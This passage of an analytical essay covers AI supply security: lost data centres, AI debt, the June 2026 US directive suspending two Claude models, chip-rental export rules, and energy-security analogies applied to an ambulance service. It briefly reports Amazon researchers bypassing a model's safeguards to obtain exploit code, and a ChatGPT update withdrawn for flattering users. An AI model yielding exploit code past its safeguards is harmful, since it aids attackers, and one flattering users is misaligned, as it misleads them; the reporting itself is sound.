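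Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that most customers had moved out of AWS's Bahrain region before it was lost. They managed this because AWS had told them to move and they had about a month after the first damage. An AI company could also copy a model's parameters to another country, but it would need chips there to run them, and few data centres have thousands to spare during a shortage.

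Plans for new capacity have also stalled. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the Emirates, but more than a year after the announcement nobody had signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The war is a plausible reason for caution, but the plan was already moving slowly before the strikes.

### Borrowed money

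Money is also an input, because building all this takes more cash than many AI companies have. In November 2026, the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* that AI financing had become "complex, circular and opaque", and that trouble in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread to others.

The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. That is more than twice the previous year's total and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also puts these companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. This figure is much larger than their debt because it includes leases, promises to buy equipment and guarantees for other firms, according to EconoTimes'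 *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

"Circular" means suppliers help finance their own customers. A chipmaker might guarantee an AI company's rent. The landlord uses the guarantee to get a loan and buys the chipmaker's chips with it. While revenue grows, everyone gains. If the AI company can't pay, the chipmaker owes the rent, and its sales are probably falling for the same reason. Nvidia has backed other companies in the supply chain in roughly this way, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

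A credit shock could stop data centre construction without any equipment failing. If a company borrows in stages to build a data centre and lenders refuse the last stage, it may have chips on order and a grid connection ready but no money to install the chips. Bloomberg reports that private lenders have already become choosier about data centres, and the Bank says that stress at one firm can affect the terms offered to similar projects.

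The telecoms crash shows how fast investment can fall. According to figures Marciniak cites, capital spending by listed US telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. Large carriers such as WorldCom failed, but demand for data kept growing, and internet companies later used the cables the failed carriers had laid.

An AI crash would probably leave less to reuse than the telecoms crash did, because processors lose value much faster than cables. But much of the current AI spending comes from companies with large profits, while many of the telecoms firms were newcomers deep in debt. In the autumn of 2026, worries about AI companies helped push major share indices down by about 4 to 6 percent over three months. The effects on other markets were limited, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing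 surges*.

In a credit shock, existing services should be safer than planned ones, because creditors who take over a data centre can earn money only if it runs. Most users would notice the same effects as in a chip shortage: higher prices, tighter limits and delays to new models. A provider that spends more on answering requests than it earns from them is an exception, because it needs new money to keep going. If investors refuse, it may have to close a service that still works. A customer with two providers would want to know whether both depend on the same investors.

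## What happens when a government or provider withdraws access?

A government order can force an AI provider to switch off a model even if the provider has all the money, chips and electricity it needs. This happened to Anthropic in June 2026, three days after it released two new models.

### The June directive

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and block any that might help an attacker.

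At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main sentence, which required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer that night. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

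The letter named a danger but gave little evidence for it. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems.

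The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. The official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official says the company did not take the concerns seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic says the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. All three spoke anonymously and had a side to defend.

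Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It argued that if a finding like this justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that can't be bypassed. It still said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

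Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that he exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

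By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests, which go to Opus 4.8 instead. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, warn it promptly about serious bypasses, and provide computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department described similar terms, according to ISMS.online (2026), under which Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, collaborate on future releases, and report malicious activity.

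These terms fit Anthropic's account of the danger better than the account Fox Business was given, that the bypass had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. If officials had still believed the latter, a classifier aimed mainly at one technique would have been a weak reason to lift the order. But the promises of cooperation may have mattered more to them than the classifier. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes had persuaded them.

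### Was this a security failure?

Anthropic's customers lost the service even though no machine had broken and nobody had attacked them. This is hard to call a security problem under the intent-based definition. The cutoff was deliberate, but it didn't exploit a weakness in the customers' systems, and the order wasn't aimed at the Americans who lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. "Safety" doesn't fit well either, because nothing the model did caused the loss.

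The definition in US law covers protecting information systems from "unauthorized" disruption. The Commerce Department authorised this disruption, but it may have lacked the power to do so. Mayer Brown points out that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the underlying technology was not transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. If a court agreed with that customer, the outage would, oddly, become unauthorised in retrospect, but the customer needed a replacement that Friday night regardless of any later ruling.

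The all-hazards definition covers the loss more easily, but NIST's list of threat sources has no obvious place for a government order. An assessor might group it with failures of outside infrastructure and estimate its likelihood from past records, but there were none. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this order the first known US use of export controls on a particular AI model for national security reasons.

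Baldwin considers only what people already have, which raises a different doubt because customers had had Fable 5 for only three days. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had built the models into their work and stopped in the middle of a task. There can't have been many such businesses after three days, though Greenberg Traurig mentions software that switches to the newest model automatically. The case is therefore much better evidence that access can disappear overnight than that losing it did great harm.

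### Four reasons to withdraw a model

A customer gets the same error message whatever the reason for a withdrawal, but the reason affects how much warning the customer gets and who can restore the service.

In a lawful restriction, a government uses a legal power to prevent some harm. The June directive is an example, unless a court finds it unlawful. A customer can't regain access by negotiating with the provider, because the provider isn't free to restore it.

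Coercion means withdrawing access, or threatening to, in order to change somebody's behaviour. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. The R Street Institute says no US company had received that label before. The administration could defend its own decision to stop using the models by saying that any buyer may refuse a supplier's terms, but this doesn't explain the restriction on contractors. Some observers saw the June directive as further punishment, and that may have been part of the motive.

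A provider may also withdraw a model for commercial reasons, as Microsoft is scheduled to do with a version of GPT-4o in October 2026. Groningen's test of GPT-4o doesn't show how well a replacement would write discharge letters, so someone has to repeat at least part of the test on the replacement before GPT-4o is retired.

Other commercial restrictions affect only some customers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand for its Kimi K3 model (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). OpenAI and Anthropic try to block customers who use their models' answers to train rival models, a practice called distillation.

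In a safety pause, a provider holds back or withdraws a model that it considers harmful. OpenAI did this in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users. Anthropic also kept an earlier Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking abilities. Few people had used that model, so few lost anything when Anthropic held it back.

### The November rule on rented chips

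Governments can also restrict the chips a developer needs. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, said the aim was to stop companies getting round the existing limits through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

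According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

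The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, so 750 would be enough for about eleven copies. But 750 chips is less than 1 percent of the kind of 100,000-chip cluster that leading companies use for training. A Chinese company could therefore still serve some customers from an unlicensed data centre abroad, but it could not do the largest training runs there.

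Moonshot is particularly exposed because it rents the computers it trains on and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who says the company expects the usual six months between major releases to become 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027.

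That forecast comes from an anonymous source and describes the worst case. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that BIS will consider licence requests one by one. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It will also be hard to tell how much of any delay the rule causes. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, was already late with its next model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation.

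People who have downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it because it is an open-weight model. They would only have to wait longer for its successor. Moonshot could lose computing power it already rents, so by Baldwin's definition the rule threatens the company's security more than its users'.

### Woodward and Rogoyski's case for treating dependence as a danger

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the United States demonstrated a previously theoretical risk in June, when it showed that it could cut off foreign users, including allies, from advanced models within days. These models can find weaknesses in a country's computer systems, which helps whoever finds them first. Attackers can use open-weight models or get round the safeguards on commercial ones, so a country could lose its best defensive tools while attackers kept theirs.

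How much this matters depends partly on how good the attackers' models are. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model, against a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. In a separate test on 41 software weaknesses, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, whereas the best closed models did so on about 20. An attacker who relied on open-weight models was still well behind. But the testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards, so the versions attackers could rent would probably have done worse.

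Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most of the danger lies in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as software that nobody has updated. Their strategy for smaller states has several layers:

- **Negotiated access.** Governments should seek published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops.
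- **Domestic operation.** A country should have enough computers at home to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services.
- **Several sources.** Organisations should use two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback.
- **Pooling.** Small states can share computing centres that none of them could afford alone.
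- **People and basic defences.** Countries should train specialists who can test and run models, and should not neglect ordinary cyber security to pay for AI.

The advice about different producer countries follows from the beta-factor model. ChatGPT and Claude run on different systems, but their developers both have to obey the US government, so one policy can affect both. On the day Lutnick eased the order on Mythos 5, another developer announced that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. A second supplier outside US jurisdiction would avoid this common cause. However, China is the only other country that produces the most advanced models, and many US allies would not want a Chinese company to handle their hospital records or defence work.

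A country that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids that problem, but governments could restrict access to these models too. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might limit access to Chinese open-weight models, two groups of technology companies and founders published statements defending open models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country should not count on being able to download a particular model when it needs it.

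One objection they answer is that export controls on software always fail, as US controls on strong encryption did in the 1990s. They reply that a control can do months or years of damage before it fails. Another objection is that AI's hacking abilities may level off, which would make an older model good enough. They reply that predictions of a plateau have usually come too soon, and point to a sixfold improvement in 18 months in one set of British tests.

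The June withdrawal may not have been an aberration, even though access returned within weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. The November rule, issued after they wrote in August, supports this because it also extends export controls to remote use, in this case of chips. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal", according to S&P Global (2026). But no government has withdrawn a widely used model in the same way since June, and one case is not enough to estimate how often it will happen.

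### Could the power to withdraw a model make people safer?

The bypass in Amazon's report seems to have been minor, but it might have been a universal jailbreak, which would have unlocked all of the model's hacking abilities. Each extra day of public access would then have let attackers find more weaknesses, including in the hospitals and power companies of countries that want assured access. A provider that runs the model on its own machines can cut off access within hours. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because copies are already on other people's computers. The think tank CEPA sees it as an advantage that no country can suddenly ban an open model, but this is a serious drawback if the model turns out to be dangerous.

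Some people who worry about AI want its development to slow down. Kahn reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration and a critic of the directive, suggested they might welcome it for that reason.

The June directive is a poor example of how to use this power, though. It restricted access by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to tell users apart, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access. It also covered only one company's models. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained in public use. Anthropic's tests suggest they did. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

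Restrictions can also move a risk elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that people who can't use a supervised service may turn to one that nobody monitors. It cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations had evidence or suspected that staff used prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but they are weaker evidence of how attackers would respond, since attackers may already have avoided supervised services.

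The argument for a power to recall dangerous models still holds despite these criticisms, but the procedure should be better than the one used in June. Woodward and Rogoyski want producer governments to publish their criteria for recalls and to let allied defenders keep access when the public loses it. Under such rules, a hospital abroad might still lose access to a model, but it would know in advance what could cause that.

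### What a middle-sized country can afford

A country could avoid foreign orders to withdraw access altogether if it trained and ran its own advanced models, which is the most ambitious version of "sovereign AI". Very few countries have the computers to do this. According to data that Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters in 2025, China had about 15 percent, and all other countries together had the remaining tenth. Only 30 countries had public cloud centres with GPUs.

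Woodward and Rogoyski separate what such a country can buy from what it can't:

| Capability | Approximate cost | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Running existing models on domestic machines for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Yes |
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or field | Under $10 million per model | Yes |
| Testing models and training people to operate them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Yes |
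| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for staff and institutions | Yes |
| Training models as good as the leaders' | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus the data centres | No |

A country that caught up once would have to keep spending more to avoid falling behind again, because the cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so a determined country can build something like last year's model.

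Britain has chosen the affordable options, none of which would have kept Fable 5 running for British users in June. It has committed £2 billion to public computing, and its public AI capacity grew about tenfold in a year. Its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain also has an institute that tests advanced models, and British companies are building a national open-weight model.

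Going further can easily cost more than the losses it would prevent. A 100,000-GPU cluster costs $3–5 billion. If a country paid $4 billion for one and it lasted five years, the hardware would cost $800 million a year, excluding electricity and staff. If the only benefit were protection against one 19-day withdrawal a year, each day without the foreign model would have to cost the country about $42 million to justify the purchase. That seems unlikely if, as in June, the same company's next-best model is still available. The purchase would be easier to justify if a foreign government cut off every advanced model for a year, or if the cluster also did useful work the rest of the time.

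Even $4 billion would not buy independence if the chips were American. The November rule still applies to covered chips after export, including when their owner changes how they are used or when they are inside foreign-made equipment. It currently concerns service to companies from China and a few other places, so it would not stop a British hospital from using a British data centre, but the same legal approach could support wider limits later. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and still depends on American chips. It accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

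A country does not need the best model for every task. The smallest open-weight model did best in the Swiss test of discharge letters. Woodward and Rogoyski think older models can handle much routine cyber defence, such as sorting security logs and deciding which software to update first. They are less confident about defence against attackers who have the newest models. For that, they think even a country as well resourced as Britain has to rely mainly on agreements with the governments that control access.

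## What can AI borrow from energy security?

Countries that depend on foreign AI resemble countries that depend on foreign oil, a problem governments have dealt with for more than a century. Shortly before the First World War, the British Navy began to switch its ships from coal to oil. Britain had its own coal but had to import oil, so an enemy could now stop the fleet by seizing an oil field or attacking a refinery. *The three perspectives on energy security* (Cherp and Jewell, 2011) quotes Churchill's answer, that safety in oil "lies in variety and variety alone". The US Navy also switched to oil, and from 1912 Congress set aside oil-rich land in California and Wyoming where the navy could drill in an emergency (Montgomery, 2026, *The Strategic Oil Reserve Explained*).

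By 1973 whole economies depended on oil. That year Arab exporters cut supplies in protest at support for Israel from the United States and other countries, and the price quadrupled. The importing countries responded in 1974 by founding the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports and have plans to cut consumption quickly.

Other energy problems were not caused by an enemy. The nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 came from human mistakes and unforeseen events. Blackouts and ageing power stations were also a concern. When governments deregulated energy in the 1980s and 1990s, they also had to worry about badly designed markets, such as California's, where Enron traders pushed up both prices and the number of blackouts. IEA's *Energy Security* now covers gas, electricity and minerals as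 well as oil, and lists threats from cyberattacks to extreme weather. Energy specialists therefore use "security" for both attacks and accidents, the all-hazards usage that Lin and colleagues resist for AI.

### The trouble with the four As

The IEA's *Emergency response and energy security* gives the official definition of energy security as "the uninterrupted availability of energy sources at an affordable price". Many researchers prefer a longer list, the four As, which the Asia Pacific Energy Research Centre introduced in 2007. As DGAP's *energy security* explains them, availability means that the resources exist, and accessibility means that a country can get them when it needs them, given its politics and technology. Affordability concerns the price, and acceptability concerns whether the public will tolerate the pollution and other side effects.

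Cherp and Jewell objected in 2014 that the four As leave open whose security is at stake, which values need protecting, and from what threats. Households want energy to be cheap, for example, but energy companies want prices high enough to repay their investments, and the 2007 report used "affordability" in the companies' sense. They also point out that the four As closely resemble a 1981 scheme for judging access to health care, which worked because everyone knew that it was the patient who needed access. Energy researchers in the 1970s didn't need to ask whose security they meant either, because they all had the oil-importing industrial countries in mind. Researchers today also study exporters, poor countries, regions and single companies.

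The four As also don't distinguish between gaining access to energy and keeping it. Extending the grid to a new village makes energy more accessible, but security, as Baldwin defines it, concerns what people already have. Later researchers mostly responded by adding dimensions to the list, and one listed 20 without settling whose security any of them concerned.

A government that promised "available and affordable AI" would face the same problem. During the 2026 memory shortage, computing stayed available to AI companies while phones became less affordable for everyone else.

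### Vital systems and three ways they fail

Cherp and Jewell instead define energy security as low vulnerability of vital energy systems. *Energy security assessment framework and three case-studies* (Cherp and Jewell, 2013) explains what "vital" and "system" mean here. A system is vital if a society depends on it to function and stay stable. Its parts form a system if they can replace one another in a disruption but things outside it cannot replace them. The British fleet and its oil supply formed a system because oil from one well could replace oil from another but coal could not. Oil was a tiny share of the energy Britain used at the time, yet it dominated the country's worries. How much people use something is therefore a poor guide to whether it is vital, and a chatbot with a billion users may be less vital than a small program in an ambulance control room.

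Cherp and Jewell found three traditions of thinking about what can go wrong. The sovereignty perspective comes from political science and deals with hostile or unreliable actors, such as a state that imposes an embargo. The robustness perspective comes from engineering and deals with natural and technical faults whose likelihood engineers can estimate, such as worn-out equipment and demand that outgrows supply. The resilience perspective comes from economics and the study of complex systems. Its supporters think they can't predict many disruptions, so they look for qualities, such as flexibility and variety, that help against surprises whatever their cause.

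The three groups ask different questions about the same problem. When people feared that the world's oil production would soon peak, engineers asked how much oil was left, political scientists asked who would control it, and people in the resilience tradition asked whether the economy could adjust to having less.

This division helps clarify the dispute over whether security requires an attacker. The sovereignty perspective is close to the intent-based definition of security, and the robustness perspective covers much of what Lin and colleagues would call safety. Energy researchers call both "security" but keep separate methods for each. But Cherp and Jewell complain that the specialists worked apart for decades and produced incompatible advice, so sharing a word did not make them cooperate.

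### An ambulance service as a vital AI system

Cherp and Jewell were writing only about energy, but their definition can be adapted to define AI security as low vulnerability of vital AI systems. A vital AI system is an AI system, together with everything it runs on, whose loss would interrupt an important social function.

Suppose an ambulance service uses a language model to transcribe emergency calls, translate for callers who don't speak the local language, and suggest how urgent each case is. A human call-taker makes the decision. The AI isn't necessarily vital just because answering emergency calls is an important social function. If call-takers can do the same work from printed cards, losing the model for an evening interrupts very little. Translation is harder to replace, especially at night, when finding an interpreter may take several minutes.

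Staffing decisions can make the system vital later. Suppose the service receives 120 calls an hour, and each call-taker can handle six without the AI or eight with it. The service needs 20 call-takers without the AI and 15 with it. If it keeps all 20, an AI failure is only an inconvenience. If it cuts the staff to 15 to save money, they can answer only 90 calls an hour when the AI fails, and the queue grows by 30 callers every hour. Because the software is the same in both cases, an assessment of the technology alone would miss the risk created by cutting staff.

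The three perspectives then suggest different questions for the service to ask:

| Perspective | Question | Possible failure | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Who could cut us off? | A foreign government orders the provider to stop | A trusted or domestic supplier |
| Robustness | What will break or run short? | Cooling fails during a heatwave, just as calls increase | Maintenance and larger equipment |
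| Resilience | Could we cope with something that isn't on our list? | A new drug causes symptoms the model always rates as minor | Experienced staff who can overrule the model or work without it |

The protections can conflict. If the service moved the model to its own basement, no foreign government could order a provider to switch it off. But a small public body with one server room would probably suffer more technical faults than a large cloud company with several sites. Cherp and Jewell warn against a country removing one vulnerability by taking on another. An ambulance service could easily do this if it asked only the first question in the table.

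### What an oil tank can do that a data centre can't

Oil stored in a tank can be used next year, but unused computing time is lost. An AI service can keep a spare server, but this reserve works differently from a tank of fuel. A tank with 90 days of fuel can supply the normal amount for 90 days or twice that amount for 45. A server doesn't run out, but it can't work at double speed in an emergency. If the service normally needs ten servers and has one spare, the spare can do a tenth of the normal work for as long as it lasts.

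Stored chips also lose value as better ones come out. If new chips offered 40 percent more computing for the same money each year, a server kept in storage for three years would do about a third as much computing as a new one at the same price. The owner would also need software that still supported it.

Oil is also easier to replace than an AI model, because a buyer who loses one seller can usually turn to another. *Lessons on Energy Security after the Hormuz Crisis* (Energy Transitions Commission, 2026) notes that even oil isn't perfectly interchangeable, since refineries have to adjust their equipment for different types of crude. But the differences between AI models are harder to see. Developers design prompts and tools around how one model behaves, and another may respond differently to the same instructions.

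Suppose the ambulance service's usual model puts 10 percent of calls in the most urgent category, and a replacement with the same prompt puts 15 percent there. On a day with 1,000 calls, the replacement marks 50 more callers for an immediate ambulance, which may leave none for some people who need one. The replacement may be no worse at judging symptoms, only more cautious, but the service has set its staffing and instructions to suit the old model. By Cherp and Jewell's test, a model that nobody has tried on the service's own calls is outside the system, much as coal was for an oil-fired ship.

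### Keeping a copy of the model

Model weights, or parameters, are in one way a better reserve than oil, because using them doesn't deplete them. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive, and a thousand ambulance services could each have a copy. The Associated Press article *Oil shock from Iran war prompts countries to open strategic reserves* (2026) explains that countries save their oil for a last resort partly because they have to replace whatever they take out. A service with a stored model has nothing to replace, so it can switch to the copy even for a ten-minute outage, and should do so now and then to check that it works.

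An open-weight model is the easiest to store because anyone can download it, but using it still requires chips, electricity and people who know how to run it. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips, so it would be an impractical reserve for one control room, though several regions might share the machines. A smaller model that transcribes and translates well enough may be the better choice, and the service's staff can judge urgency themselves during the outage.

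The copy also gets out of date. It won't include information about drugs released later, and somebody has to add new street names and fix newly discovered flaws in the software around it. These are small jobs compared with refilling an oil cavern, but people tend to neglect a reserve they never use.

With a closed model, the provider would have to cooperate. It could leave a copy with a trustee, who would release it to essential services if the company collapsed. This would improve availability but weaken confidentiality somewhat, because each extra copy is another target for thieves. It would also have been little use to foreign customers in June 2026, because Washington's directive restricted who could use the model, not just who could supply it.

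### Does the 90-day rule work, even for oil?

The hardest test of the oil rule came in 2026. Tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, almost stopped after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. On 11 March the IEA's 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than twice the previous record. They could draw on over 1.2 billion barrels of emergency stocks, plus another 600 million that companies hold under government orders (IEA, 2026).

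Montgomery expected the release to provide perhaps 3 to 4 million barrels a day for a few months, against a loss of roughly 10 million or more. The oil came out more slowly. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports about 330 million barrels released by mid-October, or around 1.5 million a day over seven months. The IEA estimated in November that the crisis had removed 2.8 billion barrels from Gulf supplies, according to Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026). The stocks had therefore replaced only about 12 percent of the missing oil.

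They may still have helped a lot. TASS's *Global oil demand to fall by 2.7 mln bpd in 2026* (2026) reports the IEA's view that prices rose less than one might have expected, thanks partly to the release and partly to existing inventories, other export routes and extra production elsewhere. The IEA organised the release, so it isn't a neutral judge, and nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed. But Montgomery's own study of earlier American releases also suggests such releases can stop prices from reaching extremes. Traders set oil prices largely through contracts for delivery one to three months ahead, so they may accept a lower price as soon as they know more oil is coming.

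The benefit of releasing oil reserves doesn't carry over well to AI. A release lowers the oil price for every buyer, including those with no stocks, but a spare model at a hospital in one city doesn't help an ambulance service in another that has lost its own. Distribution would also be a problem. The US government sells its reserve oil to the highest bidder, and if it released reserve computing the same way, the large AI companies would probably buy most of it.

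One lesson of the 2026 release is that a reserve has to match what people will lack. Most of the stocks were crude oil, with refined products mainly in Europe, according to IEA figures. But diesel was among the fuels that ran shortest, and its price passed $200 a barrel. In October the IEA's members agreed to release more than 20 million barrels of diesel as soon as possible. For the ambulance service, a matching reserve means a stored model that works with its dispatch software and can handle its callers' languages, whatever its scores on general tests.

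Reserves also need upkeep. Occhino (2026) reports in *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* that a federal watchdog found the American oil reserve was ageing, shrinking and had no target size. A government that told hospitals and ambulance services to keep backup AI models, but never inspected them, could find those backups in a similar state.

A sensible AI version of the rule would therefore require a capability instead of a quantity. The operator of a vital AI system would have to show that it could do its essential work for 90 days without its usual provider. It could rely on a stored model and shared machines, a second provider it had already tested, or enough staff to do the work by hand. The 90-day figure comes from the oil rule and has no special meaning for AI. It would have covered the 19-day loss of Fable 5 several times over and would give a customer time to move if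 a data centre were destroyed, but it would not cover a shortage lasting years, such as the one in memory chips.

Stocks are better suited to shocks than to stresses. In Daily Sabah's *IEA's Birol warns of 'biggest energy security threat in history'*, the head of the IEA says a second release of stocks would bring only temporary relief and that the solution is to open the Strait of Hormuz. Countries have since looked for more permanent protection. Shafaq News counts 25 countries that have announced new policies to replace fuels with electricity, and the IEA has identified $40 billion of possible pipelines that would bypass the strait.

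### Losing any one component

Grid operators plan so that the grid can survive the loss of any one component, such as a power station or a transmission line. Engineers call this the N−1 rule, where N is the number of components. After a failure, operators rearrange the flow of power so that the grid could survive another.

This rule is probably the most useful of the borrowed tools, because anyone can apply it without estimating probabilities or guessing at motives. The ambulance service can go through its list and ask what happens if it loses the model, then ask the same about the cloud region, the login system, the internet connection and the dispatch software. It doesn't matter whether a thief, a flood or a government order causes the loss. Many services would probably fail at the dispatch software, since they have only one. They could pass by keeping printed cards and a radio, because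 the rule should protect the service's ability to answer calls rather than the AI itself.

The rule is cheaper to meet with several small sites than with two large ones. If a service needs 100 servers and uses two sites, each must have all 100, so the service pays for 200. With three sites, any two must carry the load, so each needs 50 and the total is 150. With five sites, the total falls to 125. In general, n equal sites need n/(n − 1) times the basic capacity. A cloud company already has five sites, though a single ambulance service is unlikely to want that many.

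The answer depends on what counts as one component. Iran pumps only 3 to 4 percent of the world's crude oil, but world supply fell by about 8 percent in March 2026, according to the Energy Transitions Commission, because Iraq, Kuwait and other exporters send their oil through the same strait. A country that bought from four Gulf states would have passed the test only by counting sellers instead of shipping routes. The ambulance service would make the same mistake if it counted two AI providers behind one Cloudflare connection as two independent routes.

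Even with a correct count, the N−1 rule can miss some failures. When AWS's DynamoDB failed in October 2025, all three copies of the program at fault were still running, but a slow one had overwritten newer work. Because the rule only covers the loss of a part, it can also overlook a model that keeps running but mistakes a heart attack for indigestion. The rule also assumes one failure at a time, while an attacker may cause several at once.

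### Spare capacity that can earn its keep

A power grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. If it suddenly lost 40 percent of its generation, operators would have to cut off many customers almost at once. Some AI work can be delayed much longer. An emergency call needs an immediate response, but a discharge letter can usually wait an hour, and a company can pause the training of a new model for a day.

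Suppose a provider has 1,000 servers, of which 300 answer urgent requests and 700 do work that can wait. If it loses 400 servers, the remaining 600 can still handle all the urgent requests and some of the other work. The servers doing less urgent work therefore act as a reserve without sitting idle. This makes spare capacity cheaper in AI than in electricity, where a backup power station may go unused for most of the year. The provider also avoids storing spare chips that would become outdated.

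Spare capacity helps only if the people who need it can reach it. In March 2026 Iraq, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates could have pumped more oil, but Associated Press reports that they cut production because they were running out of storage. More wells on the same side of the Strait of Hormuz would not have helped. Similarly, 600 working servers are useless to an ambulance service that can't log in to them, or whose requests all pass through a broken network.

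Someone also has to decide which work is urgent. The provider usually can't tell from the request, and if priority were free, every customer would claim it. Charging more for priority would discourage false claims, but it would then go to whoever could pay most. Cherp and Jewell note that purely profit-driven investment in energy tends to go to the cheapest options, which are not always the most secure. There is little reason to expect AI companies to behave differently.

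A regulator could instead publish a short list of uses that get priority in a shortage. Emergency calls probably need a very small share of a large provider's capacity, so other customers would lose little. Grid operators already try to spare the lines that feed hospitals when they have to impose blackouts.

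## Which other comparisons help, and which mislead?

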